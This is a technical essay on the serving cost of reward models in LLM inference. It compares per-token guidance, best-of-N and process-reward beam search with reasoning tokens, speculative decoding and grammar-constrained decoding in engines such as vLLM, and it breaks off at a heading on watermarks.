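A logits processor is the natural place to attach a reward model, as it is for grammar masks and watermarks. vLLM's original engine, V0, let users send one with each request as a Python function. At every step, the function received the request's tokens so far and its logits, and returned adjusted logits. It could have called a reward model to compute the adjustment.

vLLM's V1 engine removed support for logits processors supplied with individual requests and accepts only those the operator loads when the engine starts. The V1 guide refers readers to a design proposal, RFC 17799, for details. It gives no specific reason for the removal, although it attributes the loss of another sampling option to limited use. It says the developers will consider restoring removed features only if there is strong demand.

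According to other documentation, the new vLLM design processes logits in whole batches for efficiency. A processor receives a table with a row of logits for each request, and can change all the rows in a few GPU operations. The engine would have to go through the rows one at a time if each request had a separate function. The change also suits V1's general aims of simpler code and almost no CPU overhead. These reasons apply to any code that users might attach, so the removal is not evidence that vLLM's developers considered reward models and rejected them.

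For a time, vLLM let developers keep using older functions written for individual requests. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* describes a wrapper, AdapterLogitsProcessor, that presents these functions as one processor for the batch. The operator loads the wrapper at startup, and it creates a function for each request that specifies one. In the source code, the wrapper calls these functions one after another at every step. If this is too slow, the documentation recommends rewriting the processor to handle whole batches.

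That wrapper belongs to an interface that vLLM has since replaced. As of version 0.18.0, Model Runner V2 did not support logits processors. vLLM later added support through a new base class, and the engine rejects any processor not built on it, according to the newer edition of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*. That edition no longer includes the section on wrapping old functions.

NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates engines, has its own adapters. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* explains that vLLM cannot accept a live function with a request, so Dynamo registers a general processor at startup and lets each request activate it through extra arguments. So far this adapter offers only a test processor, which forces the model to answer "Hello world!", but support for arbitrary processors is planned. According to NVIDIA, SGLang does accept a processor class with each request if the operator has enabled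 the feature with a server flag.

Per-token guidance is possible in vLLM, but the operator has to build it. The current interface gives a logits processor access to each request's tokens in GPU memory, and a request can pass its own settings, such as the weight w. An operator could use this interface to load a reward model like FaRMA or GenARM, but would also have to manage the reward model's cache and set aside memory for it. vLLM can skip the processing when no request in a batch needs it, but a single guided request makes the whole batch wait.

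vLLM's example for the new interface is a processor that discourages repetition, and even this simple addition takes care to write. Its code avoids checking true-or-false conditions on GPU data, because the CPU would have to wait for the results. It also won't run with speculative decoding, in which one request has several rows of logits, one for each guessed token. A reward model would have to score the candidates at each of those positions, including those after guesses that the language model later rejects.

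## What happens when a reward model scores steps or whole answers?

Scoring every token interrupts the language model hundreds of times in one answer. Scoring steps or whole answers avoids most of these interruptions. Jeong and colleagues capped a step-by-step search at 40 rounds, so a request stops for scoring at most 40 times. Best-of-N needs only one round of scoring, after all the answers are complete. Between rounds, the engine generates ordinary text without a logits processor. The two models can also use different vocabularies, because the reward model receives finished text and can tokenize it again.

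Scoring steps or whole answers avoids the constant stops but creates three other problems. The system has to wait for the slowest candidate, throws away most of the text it generates, and shows the user nothing until it has chosen a candidate.

### Most of the text is thrown away

The beam search with a process reward model described earlier starts each round of scoring with N candidates. It keeps the top k = N / M and expands each into M branches. With N = 8 and M = 4, it keeps two of the eight.

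The search therefore discards 1 − 1/M of the steps it has just written, or three quarters in this example. At the end it returns one of N complete solutions. If they are about equally long, only 1/N of the text reaches the user. Best-of-N also returns only 1/N of its text, but it completes every answer, including those that went wrong in the first line. The beam search drops such answers early and uses the freed computation to extend better ones.

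Adding candidates brings diminishing returns. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 74.0% of MATH-500 problems with four candidates. Using eight doubled the amount of text generated but raised accuracy only to 76.2%.

The kind of reward model also affects how much computation scoring takes. *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative process reward models, which score all the steps of a solution in one pass, from generative ones, which write a critique before giving a score. A generative model needs its own decode loop, so most systems that search while a user waits use the discriminative kind.

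### Waiting for the slowest candidate

The steps of a solution vary in length. Suppose four candidates generate steps of 40, 60, 80 and 200 tokens. The search can't pick the best candidates until it has scored all four, so the round lasts 200 decode steps. In that time the candidates could have produced 800 tokens, but they produce only 380.

Jeong and colleagues measured this effect with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They ran 100 problems from each of three maths datasets, one request at a time. The median share of run time spent waiting ranged from about 20% to 55% and was higher for harder problems.

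A busy engine can give the free places in the batch to other users' requests, so the operator loses less capacity to waiting than these figures suggest. Waiting still delays the user who asked for the search, and it takes up memory because the system has to keep each waiting candidate's KV cache until the scores arrive.

Best-of-N has no rounds, so the candidates wait for one another only at the end. But the user then waits for the longest answer:

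time to first visible token ≈ (tokens in the longest answer × time per output token) + scoring time

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 writes four answers of 400, 500, 600 and 1,000 tokens. At the earlier estimate of 7 milliseconds per decode step, the longest takes 7 seconds. A reward model of the same size then processes all 2,500 tokens at about 0.045 milliseconds each, which takes 0.11 seconds, less than 2% of the total wait. Almost all of the wait comes from holding back text that an ordinary chat service would have streamed from the start.

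vLLM can return several answers to one prompt and stream all of them as they are generated, but this doesn't solve the problem because an application cannot tell which one the reward model will choose. A step-by-step search can show text earlier if it keeps only one candidate per round. All later candidates then continue from that one, so the chosen step is certain to be in the final answer. The user could read the solution one step at a time, with a pause between steps.

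### Speculation helps until the GPU is busy

Jeong and colleagues built a serving system, SpecScale, to use the time that candidates would otherwise spend waiting. It develops an existing technique, speculative execution, in which a candidate that finishes a step early starts its next step at once, on the assumption that it will be selected. If it isn't selected, the system discards the extra text. Speculative execution differs from speculative decoding, which guesses the next few tokens, and from reward-guided speculative decoding, in which a reward model's score determines whether to keep text drafted by a smaller model.

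All the experiments ran on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Each was paired with a process reward model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the same family.

In the plain search, without speculation, generation took about 2.3 times as long as scoring with the 7-billion-parameter generator and four candidates. Everything else, such as scheduling, took about 7% of the time. Scoring therefore took about 28% of the total, so a reward model that returned its scores instantly would have shortened the run by little more than a quarter. Tokenization took almost another 3%, because the reward model requires its own input template and the system had to reformat the text in every round.

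Compared with no speculation, simple speculation reduced the time per token at low load but increased it beyond eight simultaneous requests, although Jeong and colleagues put the crossover at 32 when they describe their main experiments. With a beam size of four, speculation raised the average number of candidates running at once from about three per request to about six. These extra candidates need spare GPU capacity, which other requests use up as load grows.

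Speculative search also made two to three times as many scoring calls as plain search, because it scores each candidate as it finishes instead of scoring a whole round together. These smaller calls are inefficient because scoring throughput for both reward models levelled off only at around 2,048 tokens per pass, and a single step is usually far shorter. Each call also interrupts generation for every user on that GPU. An engine can process a chunk of a new prompt alongside ongoing decodes because both use the same weights, but a reward model has different weights and needs its own pass.

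SpecScale makes three changes to reduce these costs:

- **Early pruning** stops a candidate as soon as k others have scored higher, since it can no longer survive. It also ends a round once k candidates have the maximum score of 1.0.
- **Deduplication** avoids repeating identical work. Four candidates that start from the same prompt have the same logits, but existing engines run a separate pass for each. SpecScale runs one pass and samples from its logits four times. If three samples are "of" and one is "that", it continues with two sequences, one of which stands for three candidates. Between 25% and 50% of the generated tokens were common to several candidates.
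- **Lazy verification** collects scoring tasks from different requests and runs them together. It does so when the queue exceeds 2,048 tokens, when all continuations of the same parent are finished, or when one request's scoring has been put off more than a few times.

The second pruning rule can change which candidates survive, because a slower candidate might also have scored 1.0, but accuracy changed little. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, full SpecScale's accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below the plain search to 1.4 above it. The rule helped the Llama models less, because their steps received fewer perfect scores. With early pruning alone, the smaller Llama model ran slower than it did with the plain search.

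On MATH-500 with eight candidates, SpecScale generated 1.51 times as many tokens per second as plain search without speculation for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 1.43 times as many for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Its lead over other speculative systems was larger. With the 7-billion-parameter model, throughput was 2.18 times that of simple speculation and 1.87 times that of FastTTS, a system by Chen and colleagues. But simple speculation was slower than the plain search in most of these tests, so it is a weak baseline. Jeong and colleagues also had to write their own version of FastTTS, because its public code handled only one request at a time. They left out two of its four techniques, both designed for devices with very little memory.

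Even with these improvements, one GPU handled few searches per second. With the 7-billion-parameter model, four candidates, and an average of 75 milliseconds per output token, SpecScale handled about 1.6 requests per second and FastTTS about 0.8. Searches with 32 candidates were considerably slower, taking about 330 milliseconds per output token with the plain search and about 195 with SpecScale.

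### One user on a consumer GPU

Chen and colleagues designed FastTTS, originally called FlashTTS, for the opposite situation, a single user with a small GPU. They wanted small models at home to match large ones in the cloud. With an ordinary vLLM setup, a small model took about 200 seconds of search to match a large cloud model's accuracy, nearly twice as long as they report for the cloud models.

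They tested FlashTTS on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, using problems from two mathematics competitions. The generator and the reward model had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters each, though never 7 billion for both, and the search kept between 8 and 512 candidates. The baseline ran the two models as separate copies of vLLM. Chen and colleagues measured goodput, which they define as

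average tokens per candidate / average time to complete a candidate

This avoids counting text twice when the search copies a candidate to create branches. FlashTTS averaged 2.2 times the baseline's goodput, ranging from 1.2 to 5.4 times. Average latency fell by 38% to 68%, depending on the configuration. The largest goodput gain came with 512 candidates, where uneven step lengths and memory shortages hurt the baseline most.

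Part of the gain came from speculation. With one user, the GPU is mostly idle once most candidates have finished a step, because no other requests arrive to use it. FlashTTS uses this idle capacity to let candidates that scored well in the previous round continue past the current step. It stops this extra work immediately if a new request arrives. That rule would leave little room for speculation on a busy server, which is consistent with Jeong and colleagues' finding that, under load, their version of the system had higher latency than the plain search with larger models or more candidates.

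The other large gain came from dividing the memory differently between the two models. Chen and colleagues found that the reward model reached 80% of its maximum throughput with less than 1 GB of KV cache, whereas the generator needed five to ten times as much to reach 80% of its own. Scoring is a form of prefill, so a few texts are enough to keep the GPU busy, but the generator needs many candidates in memory at once.

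FlashTTS chooses the split with a simple model. Suppose the search has N candidates, and memory allows the reward model to process B_r at a time and the generator B_g. If each candidate writes S tokens, the total time is

⌈N / B_r⌉ · t_r + ⌈N / B_g⌉ · S · t_g

where t_r is the time for one scoring batch, t_g the time for one decode step, and the brackets mean rounding up. The caches for both batches must fit in the available memory. Doubling B_g halves the number of times the generator has to work through S decode steps, while each step takes only slightly longer. Doubling B_r saves little, because a scoring batch with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long. FlashTTS tries every possible value of B_r, gives the generator the remaining memory, and picks the fastest combination, all in under a millisecond.

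It also schedules candidates with the same beginning next to each other, so they can share cached text before the engine has to delete it. With only 1.5 GB of cache, this ordering raised goodput by 58%, and adding the new memory split brought the total gain to 145%.

A reward model needs only a small cache, so it fits in memory more easily than a second language model that generates text, but its weights still take up space. A 7-billion-parameter reward model has 14 GB of weights, which fill more than half of the RTX 4090's memory. When Chen and colleagues paired a reward model of that size with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, scoring took nearly as long as generation in large searches. Whether scoring is slow therefore depends heavily on the reward model's size relative to the generator's.

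### Stopping weak answers early

Best-of-N wastes less computation if the system stops bad answers before they are complete. Speculative rejection does this by starting more answers than the GPU could hold to the end, scoring the unfinished texts when memory runs short, and stopping the lowest-scoring ones to free memory for the rest. Cascade reward sampling (CARDS), from the earlier comparison, instead scores short segments and rewrites any that score too low.

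Both methods save computation only if a low early score predicts a bad answer. Per-token guidance has the same problem, because a reward model trained on complete answers can score partial ones inaccurately. Either method may therefore stop generating an answer that starts slowly but would have ended well.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring unfinished reasoning by asking for an answer early. The system runs several chains of thought in parallel. Whenever a chain reaches the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they check their work, the system copies the chain and prompts the copy for a final answer. A small verifier then estimates the probability that each answer so far is correct. Once the highest estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops all the chains and returns the answer with that estimate.

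The verifier is a single transformer layer that takes as input the hidden states, or internal vectors, that the language model has already computed for the answer's tokens. It scores all the candidates together, so it can take into account that several chains reached the same result. Scoring 16 candidates takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 130 seconds for GenSelect, which prompts a language model to compare the solutions.

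On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this system reached the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. When Kim and colleagues let all 64 chains finish and used the verifier only to choose among them, accuracy was up to 6% higher than with other methods. The method works for questions with short answers that software can compare across candidates, but it would be hard to apply to an essay. Its verifier is also trained on one language model's hidden states, so developers would have to train a new verifier for each different model. The serving engine would also have to expose those states.

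### What vLLM removed

vLLM once had a built-in option for choosing among complete answers, called best_of. It came from an early OpenAI interface. The engine generated several answers and returned those with the highest cumulative log-probability, meaning the ones that the language model itself considered most likely. This ranking involves no reward model, so best_of was a different method from the best-of-N described here, despite the name.

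In RFC 13361, a proposal to vLLM's other developers, Woosuk Kwon, the first author of the PagedAttention paper, argued for dropping the option from V1. He wrote that very few people used it and that users had found log-probability to be an unreliable guide to quality. OpenAI's current interface, Claude and Gemini no longer offered it. Keeping a running total of log-probability for every answer also made the engine more complex. Anyone who still wanted the option could request several answers with their log-probabilities and compare them.

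The complaint about quality is an argument against log-probability as a score, and reward models exist partly to provide a better one. Removing best_of also took nothing away from developers who used a reward model, because best_of ranked answers by log-probability. They needed the separate option n, which returns several answers to one prompt, and V1 supports it. In *V1 engine implements parallel sampling*, a code contribution that vLLM's developers merged in February 2025, afeldman-nm (2024) notes that this feature is implemented outside the engine.

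vLLM's developers have also moved conventional beam search out of the engine's core. In their account of version 0.6.0, they report profiling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 and finding that vLLM spent only 38% of its time running the model on the GPU. One cause was that the GPU waited while the CPU scheduled requests and processed outputs. The developers had chosen this design partly because it made complicated cases, such as scheduling for beam search, easier to implement.

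Version 0.6.0 began to process the output of one step while the GPU ran the next. This works for an ordinary request because the engine can run the next step as if the request will continue. Conventional beam search selects which sequences to keep after every token, so the engine must process each result before it can start the next step. This is a plausible reason for moving beam search out of the engine, though the account of version 0.6.0 does not announce the move.

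vLLM's current code runs beam search in the layer that receives users' requests, and treats each new beam as a new request. Prefix caching can save the engine from recomputing the text that beams share, but for models with a separate encoder, the engine reruns the encoder for every new beam, according to a comment in the code. The search still ranks sequences by log-probability.

A search with a process reward model can follow the same pattern. An application has the engine stop at the end of a step, sends the candidates to the reward model, and submits the ones it keeps as new requests. It does this once per step, so the overhead of a new request matters much less than it would at every token. But the engine doesn't track which requests belong to the same search, so it may delete a shared beginning from its cache just before another candidate needs it. FlashTTS had to change vLLM's scheduler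 to prevent this.

### Selection in a layer above the engine

NVIDIA offers a framework, Scaffolding, for building such applications. NVIDIA's *Inference Time Compute Implementation in TensorRT LLM* explains that engines such as TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang run both language models and reward models efficiently, but handle only single requests. Scaffolding coordinates several requests from outside the engine. A developer writes a controller, which defines the procedure, and connects it to workers, which carry out individual tasks by calling an engine, an outside service or a tool.

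Scaffolding includes controllers for best-of-N, scoring with a process reward model, majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search, a more compute-intensive way of exploring partial solutions. It therefore supports selection by a reward model without changing the engine's decode loop.

NVIDIA's detailed example, however, concerns reasoning tokens. It implements Dynasor-CoT, which regularly prompts a reasoning model for its current answer and ends the chain of thought once several answers in a row agree. NVIDIA's next post on the framework, *Joint Optimization of Agent Applications and TensorRT-LLM*, applies the framework to groups of agents that search the web and write reports. The post lists combining agents with methods such as best-of-N as future work.

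Red Hat documents a similar library, ITS Hub, for its OpenShift AI platform. According to Red Hat's *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, best-of-N works with any model behind an OpenAI-compatible interface and needs no additional infrastructure. In the example, the language model that wrote the answers also judges them, so the operator doesn't have to host a trained reward model. Beam search with a process reward model requires additional infrastructure and the experimental version of the library.

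## How do the two approaches compare on one request?

The measurements so far come from different models, GPUs and tasks, so they don't show how reasoning tokens and reward models would compare on the same request. A worked example can. It is arithmetic under stated assumptions, not a measurement:

- The language model and the reward model have 8 billion parameters each. At 2 bytes per parameter, each takes up 16 GB.
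- The prompt is 500 tokens long, and so is the answer that the user receives.
- A decode step takes 20 milliseconds, however many requests share it.
- Each token takes up 128 KiB of KV cache.

The cache figure follows from the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for this size. Each head has 128 dimensions, because the model divides vectors of 4,096 numbers among 32 attention heads. By the earlier formula for cache size, with 2 bytes per number, one token needs

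2 · 32 · 8 · 128 · 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, arrives at the same figure, 0.13 MB.

The 20-millisecond step represents a busy server. By Singh's figures, an H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights. In the remaining 15 milliseconds, it could read at most 51 GB of cache, enough for about 390,000 tokens across all users.

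The example gives reasoning and best-of-N the same number of decoded tokens. It does not assume that their answers are equally good.

### Seventy seconds or ten

Without any extra computation, the model writes its answer in 500 steps, which take 10 seconds. The user can read along almost from the start.

Suppose the model first writes 3,500 reasoning tokens, which the product hides. The user then waits 3,500 × 0.02 = 70 seconds for the first visible word and 80 seconds for the complete answer. The engine decodes 4,000 tokens in total.

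Best-of-8 also decodes 4,000 tokens, as eight answers of 500. The engine can decode all eight in parallel, so they are ready after 500 steps, or 10 seconds. The reward model then processes the prompt once and all eight answers, 4,500 tokens in total. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 72 trillion operations. An H100 can perform up to 989.5 trillion per second, and at half that rate scoring takes 0.15 seconds. If the reward model has to process the prompt again with each answer, scoring covers 8,000 tokens and takes 0.26 seconds. The user has a complete answer about a minute before the first word of the reasoning model's answer would appear.

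The whole difference in delay comes from whether the engine can do the work in parallel. It needs 3,500 steps to write the reasoning tokens because each one depends on those before it, but it can write all eight answers in the same 500 steps because they don't depend on one another.

Per-token guidance behaves differently again. With ten candidates for each of the 500 answer tokens, the reward model scores 5,000 candidates. If it keeps a KV cache, it processes just those 5,000 tokens and the prompt. If it rereads the whole text for every candidate, it processes

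10 · [(500 + 1) + (500 + 2) + … + (500 + 500)] ≈ 3.75 million tokens

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) describes the same gap in general terms. For k candidates and m generated tokens, the work grows with km² if the reward model has no cache and with km if it has one.

Processing 3.75 million tokens would take an H100 at least 61 seconds at its peak rate. An operator who received one such request per second would need more than sixty H100s for the reward model alone. With a cache, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a second in total, and most of the added time comes from an extra pass of the reward model at every token. If that pass takes as long as a decode step, the text still starts immediately, but each token takes 40 milliseconds and the full answer takes 20 seconds instead of 10.

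The table leaves out the prefill of the prompt, which takes about 0.02 seconds.

| | Plain answer | Reasoning tokens | Best-of-8 | Per-token guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens decoded by the language model | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Tokens processed by the reward model | 0 | 0 | 4,500 | 5,500 (3.75 million without a cache) |
| First visible token | 0.02 s | 70 s | 10.15 s | 0.04 s |
| Complete answer | 10 s | 80 s | 10.15 s | 20 s |
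| Decoded tokens outside the final answer | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Largest KV cache | 0.13 GB | 0.59 GB | 0.59 GB | 0.26 GB |
| KV cache over time, in token-steps | 0.4 million | 10.0 million | 1.25 million | 0.75 million |
| Extra model weights | 0 | 0 | 16 GB | 16 GB |

For per-token guidance, the cache figures cover both models and assume that the candidates share the cache of the text so far. Per-token guidance also takes twice as long per step, so it occupies slightly more memory over time than best-of-8, even though it uses 0.75 million token-steps and best-of-8 uses 1.25 million.

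### The same cache for an eighth of the time

Reasoning and best-of-8 use the same amount of cache memory at their peak, but reasoning holds its cache for 4,000 steps and best-of-8 for only 500. The reasoning request ends with 4,500 tokens in the cache, 500 from the prompt and 4,000 from the output. Best-of-8 also ends with 4,500, from one shared copy of the prompt and eight answers of 500 tokens each. Both average 2,500 tokens over the request.

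Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, argue that memory held over time is a better measure of a request's cost than its number of tokens, because cache space usually limits how many requests an engine can run. Their formula is almost identical to the earlier one for token-steps. Here it gives

reasoning: 500 · 4,000 + 4,000² / 2 = 10.0 million

best-of-8: 500 · 500 + 8 · 500² / 2 = 1.25 million

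Even if the engine stored the prompt eight times, best-of-8 would need 3.0 million token-steps, less than a third of the reasoning figure. Engines with paged memory avoid the copies, but sharing the prompt in memory does not by itself reduce the time spent reading it. An ordinary attention computation reads the shared part again for each answer, and avoiding those extra reads requires a specialised one.

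*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds memory reads to arithmetic by counting each byte of cache read as the number of operations the GPU could have performed in the same time. It assumes that parallel answers share the reads of the prompt. Singh's specifications for NVIDIA's B200 give 281 operations per byte. With Llama's dimensions, the reasoning request then takes about 440 trillion equivalent operations and best-of-8 about 110 trillion.

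That formula leaves out the reward model, because Sadhukhan and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the answers is correct. Adding the 72 trillion operations of scoring, and a little for the reward model's attention, raises the total for best-of-8 to about 185 trillion. If the eight answers cannot share reads of the prompt, the total rises to about 250 trillion. Best-of-8 performs more arithmetic than reasoning, but its total on this measure is still lower because the reasoning model spends so much time rereading its own long text.

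Neither the computation a request requires nor its delay is by itself a reason to prefer reasoning tokens to best-of-N. Both are strong reasons against per-token guidance without a cache. With a cache, the extra pass in every decoding step is a stronger objection than the total computation.

### What still counts against best-of-N

The reward model's 16 GB of weights stay in memory even when unused. The same space would hold about 122,000 tokens of cache, enough for 49 reasoning requests of average size.

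Whether this is a good trade depends on the traffic. At one request per second, an operator has on average 80 reasoning requests in progress, because each takes 80 seconds, and their caches fill about 26 GB. With best-of-8, the same traffic keeps only about ten requests in progress. Each generates eight answers, so the batch still holds 80 sequences, but the cache takes only 3.3 GB. The reward model brings the total to about 19 GB beyond the language model's own weights, which is still less than reasoning needs. The two approaches need equal memory at about 0.7 requests per second. Below that rate, best-of-8 needs more, because the reward model takes up more memory than the smaller cache saves.

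This calculation assumes that every request uses best-of-8. If only one request in twenty does, the operator needs twenty times as much total traffic to justify the reward model. Reasoning tokens have no such threshold, because the operator already runs the model that produces them.

The eight answers also have to finish together to be useful, but engines schedule them as separate sequences. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of stalling because memory runs out. The chance that at least one stalls is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and the user has to wait for it. A single reasoning request with the same risk would stall only 5% of the time, although in practice its risk would be higher because it stays in memory longer.

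Schedulers can treat related sequences as a group, but this takes additional software. Yang and colleagues built such a scheduler on top of vLLM for programs that send several parallel requests and need all the results. In one test, they ran two document-merging programs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a single A100. The programs took 210 seconds on average when they shared the memory equally, and 166 seconds when one had priority until it no longer needed the memory. Neither program finished later than with equal sharing.

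The two methods are harder to compare on discarded output. Both decode 4,000 tokens and give the user 500, so the amount of computation doesn't distinguish them, though who pays for the unseen tokens may. But the model can use everything in its reasoning when it writes the answer, while a rejected candidate contributes nothing to the text of the chosen one, even if its second paragraph is better.

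Best-of-8 also prevents streaming, which is a clear disadvantage compared with a plain answer that begins at once. But this is a weak reason to prefer hidden reasoning, which keeps the user waiting seven times as long as best-of-8 in this example. A reasoning product can at least show a summary of the model's progress during the wait.

### Assumptions that would change the result

**Answer length** matters most for the delay. Best-of-N shows nothing until every candidate is finished, so it becomes the slower of the two to show text once the answer is longer than the reasoning. For a 4,000-token report with the same 3,500 reasoning tokens, the reasoning model begins to show text after 70 seconds and best-of-8 after 80. Best-of-8 also decodes 32,000 tokens to the reasoning model's 7,500, and uses 66 million token-steps of memory to its 32 million. In the original example, a single 1,000-token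 candidate would double the wait from 10 seconds to 20.

**Load** makes each step take longer. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, profiled vLLM on H100s and found that as batches grow, throughput levels off while latency keeps rising almost in proportion. They attribute the plateau to KV cache reads, which use up the memory bandwidth while most of the arithmetic capacity stays idle. Long sequences reach this limit sooner. Singh calculates that for Llama 3 8B with 128 sequences in a batch, cache reads overtake weight reads at 957 tokens of context per sequence. The best-of-8 answers reach that length only as they finish. The reasoning request passes it after 457 output tokens and continues to 4,500 tokens of context, so on a crowded server it slows every request in the batch.

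Scoring accounts for only 1.5% of the user's wait in the example, compared with the 28% of run time that Jeong and colleagues measured for step-by-step search. At one request per second, though, scoring takes up 15% of an H100's time, and a shared GPU cannot generate text during that time. On an idle H100, a decoding step could take as little as 4.8 milliseconds. The reasoning user would then wait about 17 seconds for the first word, and the best-of-8 user would wait about 2.5 seconds for the whole answer.

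**Reward-model size** affects per-token guidance most because the reward model runs at every token. Deng and Raffel calculated that guidance by GPT-2 Small multiplied the compute needed for decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by 1.03 for a Llama model with 65 billion parameters. In the example, FaRMA, the reward model by Rashid and colleagues, would process about 500 tokens instead of 5,000, but it would still run at every step.

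For best-of-8, a reward model with 1 billion parameters would need 2 GB for its weights and break even with reasoning at less than 0.1 requests per second. One with 70 billion parameters would need 140 GB, more than an H100 can hold. A generative reward model that wrote a 500-token critique of each answer would double the number of decoded tokens and add another 10 seconds.

**A larger language model** may be a better use of the computation than either method. In tests of Qwen3 models on competition maths, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was generally more effective than sampling more answers or reasoning for longer. An operator with an 8-billion-parameter model might therefore do better to switch to a larger one.

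**Using candidates that reason** removes most of the advantage of best-of-N. The example compares eight direct answers with one chain of thought, but an operator who already serves a reasoning model would more likely sample eight chains of thought, each with its own answer. The engine would then decode 32,000 tokens and use 66 million token-steps of memory, more than six times as much as a single chain. The user would see nothing for 80 seconds instead of 70, then receive the whole answer at once.

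## Why were other additions to the decoding loop accepted?

Developers have added a second language model, grammar checks, watermarks and safety classifiers to the decode loop or directly alongside it. vLLM's V1 engine, for example, fully supports speculative decoding and grammar-constrained output, even though its developers removed per-request logits processors. Something more specific than extra work in the loop must therefore separate reward models from these additions.

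### A second model that speeds up decoding

Speculative decoding is the most direct counterexample, because it also puts a second model in the loop. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model processes all five in one pass. This gives its own probabilities for each position and for the position after the last guess.
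3. The engine checks the guesses in order and accepts or rejects each one.
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the remaining guesses and samples a replacement. If it accepts all five, it samples a sixth token from the large model's probabilities.

Let q(v) be the probability that the draft model gave to its guess v, and p(v) the probability that the large model gives it. The engine accepts the guess with probability

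min(1, p(v) / q(v))

After a rejection, it samples the replacement in proportion to max(0, p(v) − q(v)), so it picks only tokens that the draft model underrated.

Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and only two words can follow. The draft model gives "late" a probability of 60% and "full" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. If the draft model proposes "full", the engine always accepts it. If it proposes "late", the engine accepts it half the time and otherwise replaces it with "full". "Late" therefore appears in 30% of cases and "full" in 70%, the same as when sampling from the large model alone.

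A poor draft model wastes time but cannot make the text worse, so an operator can install or replace one without retesting the quality of the answers. A reward model changes the text, so a poor one can make the answers worse.

If every guess has the same independent chance α of acceptance and the draft model makes γ guesses, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens

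With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and five guesses from the draft model, each pass of the large model yields 3.7 tokens on average. If a pass of the draft model takes 5% as long as a pass of the large one, decoding becomes almost three times as fast. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters.

Speculative decoding also wastes arithmetic. In this example it increases the total by about 70%, assuming the draft model needs 5% of the large model's arithmetic per token. At low load this adds little time, because the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. By the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, the speed advantage disappears at about 95 simultaneous requests, even before counting the draft model's time.

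The limit can be lower in practice. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested speculative decoding in vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model running as a coding agent. With one request at a time, the EAGLE-3 method was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding, but speculation became slower than ordinary decoding when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also measured several methods in vLLM. Checking by the large model took most of the time, and the gains fell well short of the theoretical maximum.

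However, the effect of load varies between models. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Long contexts may partly explain this, because reading a long KV cache leaves arithmetic capacity free even in a large batch.

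Despite these limits, *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* calls speculative decoding a standard method. EAGLE-3 also removes the need to host a separate draft model by attaching a small draft head to the large model's internal layers. According to LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025), which describes EAGLE-3's use on Google's Vertex AI platform, the head is 2% to 5% of the large model's size and makes decoding about two to three times as fast.

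### Masks prepared while the GPU is busy

Unlike speculative decoding, constraining output to a grammar changes the text. Blocking the forbidden tokens is easy, but it is harder to work out, at every step, which of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary the grammar allows.

*XGrammar* (2024) moves this work out of the GPU's way. The list of allowed tokens, called a mask, depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can prepare it while the GPU computes the logits. The two meet just before sampling. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) expresses the resulting step time as

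max(model pass, mask computation) + synchronisation + token selection

If the model pass takes 20 milliseconds and the mask takes 1, the mask adds only the time needed to synchronise. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that llguidance, a competing system, took about 0.25 milliseconds per token for one tool-calling format and over 1 millisecond for another. XGrammar was fast at each token but needed more than a second to prepare a new grammar, which is a problem for agents whose tools keep changing. XGrammar-2 cut this preparation to about 10 milliseconds.

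The overlap helps only if the mask is ready before the logits. In the tests in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), XGrammar's average time per token ranged from 26 to 649 milliseconds across tests and was longest for complex grammars. At the longest times, a GPU that finishes its pass in 20 milliseconds would spend most of its time waiting. The paper's own method was up to 700 times as fast as the best alternative on programming-language grammars. Grammar checks can be as slow as a reward model, but developers kept making them faster because users needed output that other software could read.

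Like the grammar check, the reward models in FaRMA and GenARM can run at the same time as the language model, unlike the one in the original per-token method. But they either compete with the language model for its GPU or need one of their own, while the grammar check uses a CPU that the server already has.

### A watermark that picks among candidate tokens

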